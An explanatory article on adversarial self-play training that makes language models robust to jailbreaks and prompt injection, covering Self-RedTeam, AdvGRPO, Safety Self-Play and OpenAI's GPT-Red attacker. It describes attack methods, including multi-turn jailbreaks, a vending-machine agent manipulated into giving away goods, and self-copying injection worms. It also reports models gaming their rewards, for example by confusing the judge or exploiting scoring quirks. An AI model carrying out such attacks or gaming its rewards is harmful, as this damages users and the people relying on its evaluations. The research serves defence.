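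They proved that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate every response as safe. The proof assumes that refusing always earns zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero. If any prompt earned it less, the attacker would switch to that prompt. But the proof uses a simpler reward than the one in training. With the equal weights in the table, a defender can earn zero by giving a harmful answer to a request that the judge considers harmless. The guarantee also depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium, so the experiments are better evidence of what the method achieves.

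### Self-play and one-sided training

The main comparison was with *defender-only* training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training for both versions also included the original model's own answers, to preserve its conversational ability. The two attack columns show the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded.

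| Training | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model considerably harder to attack than defender-only training did, with almost no change in over-refusal. However, self-play showed no advantage on a third collection of jailbreaks, where 10.6% succeeded against the self-play model and 10.4% against the defender-only model.

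During training, the defender-only model soon gave almost no harmful answers to its fixed attacks, whereas the self-play defender struggled at first because its opponent kept changing. A developer comparing their training scores would therefore have chosen the defender-only model, even though it was less robust.

The practice on ordinary answers made the model less robust. Without it, self-play reduced the success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks to 27.2%, but evaluators preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's in only 21.0% of comparisons.

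In *attacker-only* training, the defender stays frozen. The attacker kept winning, but 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 recognised tactics. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker-only model also preserved the intent of its seed only about 60% of the time, so part of its success came from changing the task. Liu and colleagues also report that the original model assigned much lower probability to the wording of the self-play attacks. This is weaker evidence of new strategies, because odd wording can be improbable too.

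The value of private reasoning depended on the model. Without it, the Qwen model resisted attacks slightly better than it did with the full method, but answered 94.8% of disguised harmless requests instead of 96.9%. A Llama model answered 93.6% of these requests when trained with private reasoning and only 52.8% when trained without it.

The researchers also used attack methods that adapt to the finished model. One of them, PAIR, repeatedly refines a single prompt. Its success rates against three Qwen models fell from 22–31% to 11–19%. X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out over several messages, still succeeded 62–80% of the time, down from 76–88%. Each Self-RedTeam round is one request and one response, which may be why it gives so little protection against longer conversations. Neither PAIR nor X-Teaming learns over many training runs, so an attacker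 trained for the purpose might succeed even more often.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, because the model had to write the attacks as well as answer them. When both methods included practice on ordinary answers, the training times were about the same.

### Separate attackers and defenders

AdvGame, another method from 2025, trains two separate models. It compares pairs of outputs and shifts each model towards the output that served its role better. Its developers also tried *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, but found it unstable when both sides were learning. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made GRPO work in a method called AdvGRPO.

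GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four attacks earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Their scores are then about −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 1.7, so training pushes the attacker strongly towards the last attack. If all four earn 0, the attacker learns nothing from them because no attack did better than the others. A defender that blocks everything early in training can therefore stop the attacker from improving.

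AdvGRPO addresses this by training only the attacker at first, against GPT-4.1, a relatively strong model. This stage starts with single messages and moves on to conversations. The attacker and a new defender then take turns learning, with each frozen while the other updates. In a conversation, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, and every message receives its own reward.

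The attacker also earns points for staying on its assigned goal and strategy, which gives it something to learn from while all its attacks are failing. The defender's reward depends on safety for harmful requests and on helpfulness for harmless ones. The program calculates the comparison separately for each type of reward before combining the results, because otherwise the reward that varies most would outweigh the others.

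Both sides found ways to earn reward without attacking or defending as intended. Some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to do so, and a defender could confuse the judge by replying in an unexpected language. Bullwinkel and colleagues added simple rules that set the reward to zero in such cases.

The trained attacks worked well on models that the attacker had never encountered. The defenders were about as safe as those from earlier methods and kept their general abilities. Language models whose safety training had been removed were willing to attack but not automatically good at it. The attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not help. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defender may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

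### Returning to past failures

A defender that always faces the latest attacks may forget how to resist older ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store failures and bring them back. Like Self-RedTeam, their Safety Self-Play method uses one model in both roles. A judge scores each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the program converts this score $S$ into two rewards that add up to 1:

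$$r_{\text{attack}} = \frac{S-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{defence}} = \frac{5-S}{4}$$

When the defender's reward is below a threshold, the attack goes into a pool. When the attacker's reward is too low, its goal goes into another. The program chooses which items to replay using the score

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ controls how strongly the program favours neglected items. With 100 items and $c=0.5$, an attack that the defender handled very badly ($\bar r = 0.1$) and has already replayed nine times scores 1.24. One that it handled less badly ($\bar r = 0.4$) but has never replayed scores 1.67, so it comes first. An item leaves the pool once the model does well enough on it.

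Wang and colleagues tested the method against six existing types of jailbreak. On an undefended Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the attacks succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time. After training, they succeeded between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time. The method had the lowest attack success rate of any defence in the comparison for five of the six attacks on Qwen, but for only three on Vicuna, an older model. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much replay contributed.

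Unlike Self-RedTeam, this method trains only on harmful goals, and its defence reward is highest for a refusal or safe redirection. The reward does not encourage answering harmless requests, so a low attack success rate could come partly from over-refusal.

### Training GPT-Red

The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, takes on a much wider range of tasks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it, mainly to find prompt injections. The loop works as follows:

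1. The program chooses a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may write and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender reveal simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it may edit.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, observes the result and revises it. It has a limited number of trials, and can write code to test many variants.
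4. It submits a final attack. The program discards the trial runs.
5. The program checks that the attack obeys the rules, and gives a reward of zero if it does not.
6. It inserts a valid attack into the task and lets the defender continue from that point.
7. It checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the task, then updates both models.

The attacker and defender can both fail, as when the defender ignores the planted instructions but also abandons the user's task. The game is therefore not strictly zero-sum, so the usual equilibrium guarantees do not apply directly.

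The trial runs make the attacker much more effective. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared many independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, in which the attacker could learn from each failure. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. GPT-Red also sometimes receives a full record of the defender's actions and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Few outside attackers would have this information, but it helps developers find weaknesses sooner.

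OpenAI built the training tasks from those it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as browsing, handling email, calling other programs and writing code. When it teaches a new skill, it can therefore adapt those tasks to practise attacks too. Some tasks involve images, and others are jailbreaks.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published safety training run.

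### What counts as a valid attack

An attacker that could edit any part of a task would win easily and teach the defender little. GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions. Programs and judge models check each attack, and sometimes they also check its length or format. If an attack replaces an image, the new image must preserve the facts the defender needs for its task.

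Jailbreaks need other checks. The program rejects attacks that draw harmful output from the defender but give the attacker no new information, such as when the attacker writes out harmful material itself and asks the defender only to translate it. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

Some tasks still have loopholes. In direct injections, GPT-Red's precursors often exploited unclear instructions or quirks of the scoring program to make a reasonable response count as a failure. Wallace and colleagues note that such errors and ambiguities can keep any model from reaching a perfect score. They can also distort training, because a defender may learn to satisfy the scoring program instead of the user.

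### Frozen and learning attackers

To test the value of a learning attacker, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injections in which they trained the same type of defender against three attackers. Two were frozen models that followed written instructions to attack, one with trial runs and one without. The third learned throughout. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust at the end, on tests not seen in training.

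During training, the attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a method that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. The more complicated attacks appeared only later. To check whether the attacker was just cycling through old attacks, the researchers tested saved versions of it against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, which suggests that they had gained new skills without losing the old ones.

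An attacker trained against a fixed defender got good at beating it but did worse against others. Even when the defender also learned, an attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The developers therefore used many defenders with different strengths, for much the same reason that RAP uses many adversaries.

To see whether this produced different attacks, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders. Many attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

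### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by reproducing the scenarios of a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. These scenarios differed from GPT-Red's training tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%.

The gap comes partly from training and partly from being able to try out attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not try out its attacks. With trial runs it did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of whole classes of attack, or new situations to attack in, that GPT-Red would not consider. The competition's scenarios and goals were set in advance, which left people less room to do so.

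In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent on ten tasks that involved stealing simulated data, and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation of the agent, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A future adversary could also practise on a simulation before attacking the real system.

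### How GPT-5.6 became more robust

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against other defenders before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which was released in 2026. GPT-Red's weights did not change as GPT-5.6 learned, so GPT-5.6 trained against a fixed adversary, although one that had learned to attack a wide range of models.

Across several releases, the process looks more like iterated adversarial training. OpenAI had trained its models against attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement. Each release could then be a harder target for the next attacker.

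OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain withheld from training | Mostly GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Replay of the injection competition | GPT-Red, with trial runs | Less than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Original entries in the injection competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one scoring error |
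| One class of direct injection | An early version of GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row shows the weakest result, which is probably also the most informative about unfamiliar situations. In one test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. This is a harder test than splitting the attacks at random. For other tests, they withheld one dataset from each area of training and the entire area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, but its failure rates ranged from 11% to nearly half. Some of the failures may be scoring errors.

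In the replay, GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and improve them, so the test resembles a real attack more closely than one with a fixed set of attacks. The success rate is an average over attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the successes may come from a few weak scenarios, so the true risk could be much lower. The test also left out OpenAI's other safeguards around its models.

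OpenAI reports even lower failure rates for direct injections, with only 0.05% of GPT-Red's succeeding against the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company found no loss of ordinary ability and no sign that the model had become robust by refusing legitimate requests. By contrast, making robots and Go programs robust often worsened their performance when nobody attacked them.

### A self-reinforcing cycle?

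OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel" in which each model helps build a stronger attacker and each attacker helps make the next model more robust. Some evidence suggests that this cycle has begun. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model release, and attackers and defenders improved together in the smaller experiments. GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks written by people, which suggests that it learned more than how to recognise GPT-Red's style.

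But GPT-Red wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then carried out much of the testing. If GPT-Red consistently fails to find some kind of attack, GPT-5.6 is not trained against it, and most of the tests will not reveal the gap. Withholding GPT-Red's strongest attacks from training does not solve this, because the same attacker wrote them. The human attacks did not come from GPT-Red, but the people who wrote them had not developed them against GPT-5.6.

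A more demanding test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it from a separate starting point, as Tseng and colleagues did with their Go programs. In that study, defenders that beat every familiar adversary still lost to new ones. GPT-Red can adapt its text to GPT-5.6 during trial runs, but further training might give it skills that those runs don't. If OpenAI trains the next version of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, that could provide part of this test. A sharp rise in successful attacks would mean that the current figures overstate the model's robustness, although the training cycle is meant to find such attacks.

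The cycle also needs attacks that sometimes succeed. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to provide better training for future attackers. This is plausible while the attacker still succeeds often enough to learn which changes help. If nearly every attack fails, the attacker may stop improving for lack of useful feedback, even though the model still has weaknesses.

GPT-Red has been trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results for prompt injection may not carry over to them. OpenAI called robustness to prompt injection a "hard, open problem" in November 2025, and The Decoder reported the following month that the company thought prompt injection might never be fully solved.

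### Injections that copy themselves

An attacker searches only for the attacks it is rewarded for finding. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, describes what happened when OpenAI gave attackers an additional goal. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the attack had to make an agent carry out an unwanted task and also copy the injection into its own output, such as an email or a file. Another agent that read the output could then receive the same instructions, much as a computer worm spreads between machines.

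OpenAI found these attacks in June, during its work on GPT-5.6. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that an attacker in the style of GPT-Red, built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, discovered the email and file versions against agents that used the same model. In a third case, GPT-5.5 found an attack on an agent that also ran on GPT-5.5 and used the messaging service Slack. The developers therefore didn't need a strong attacker once they had thought of the goal.

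All of this happened in simulation. OpenAI's examples involved one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, reports no known cases outside controlled tests. The vulnerable agents ran on models older than GPT-5.6, so the examples do not measure how well GPT-5.6 resists injections.

OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it helps train future models, and expects those models to resist self-copying injections better. To limit the harm if a model does follow an injection, Cross suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files. This would slow the spread of an injection that no attacker had found during training.
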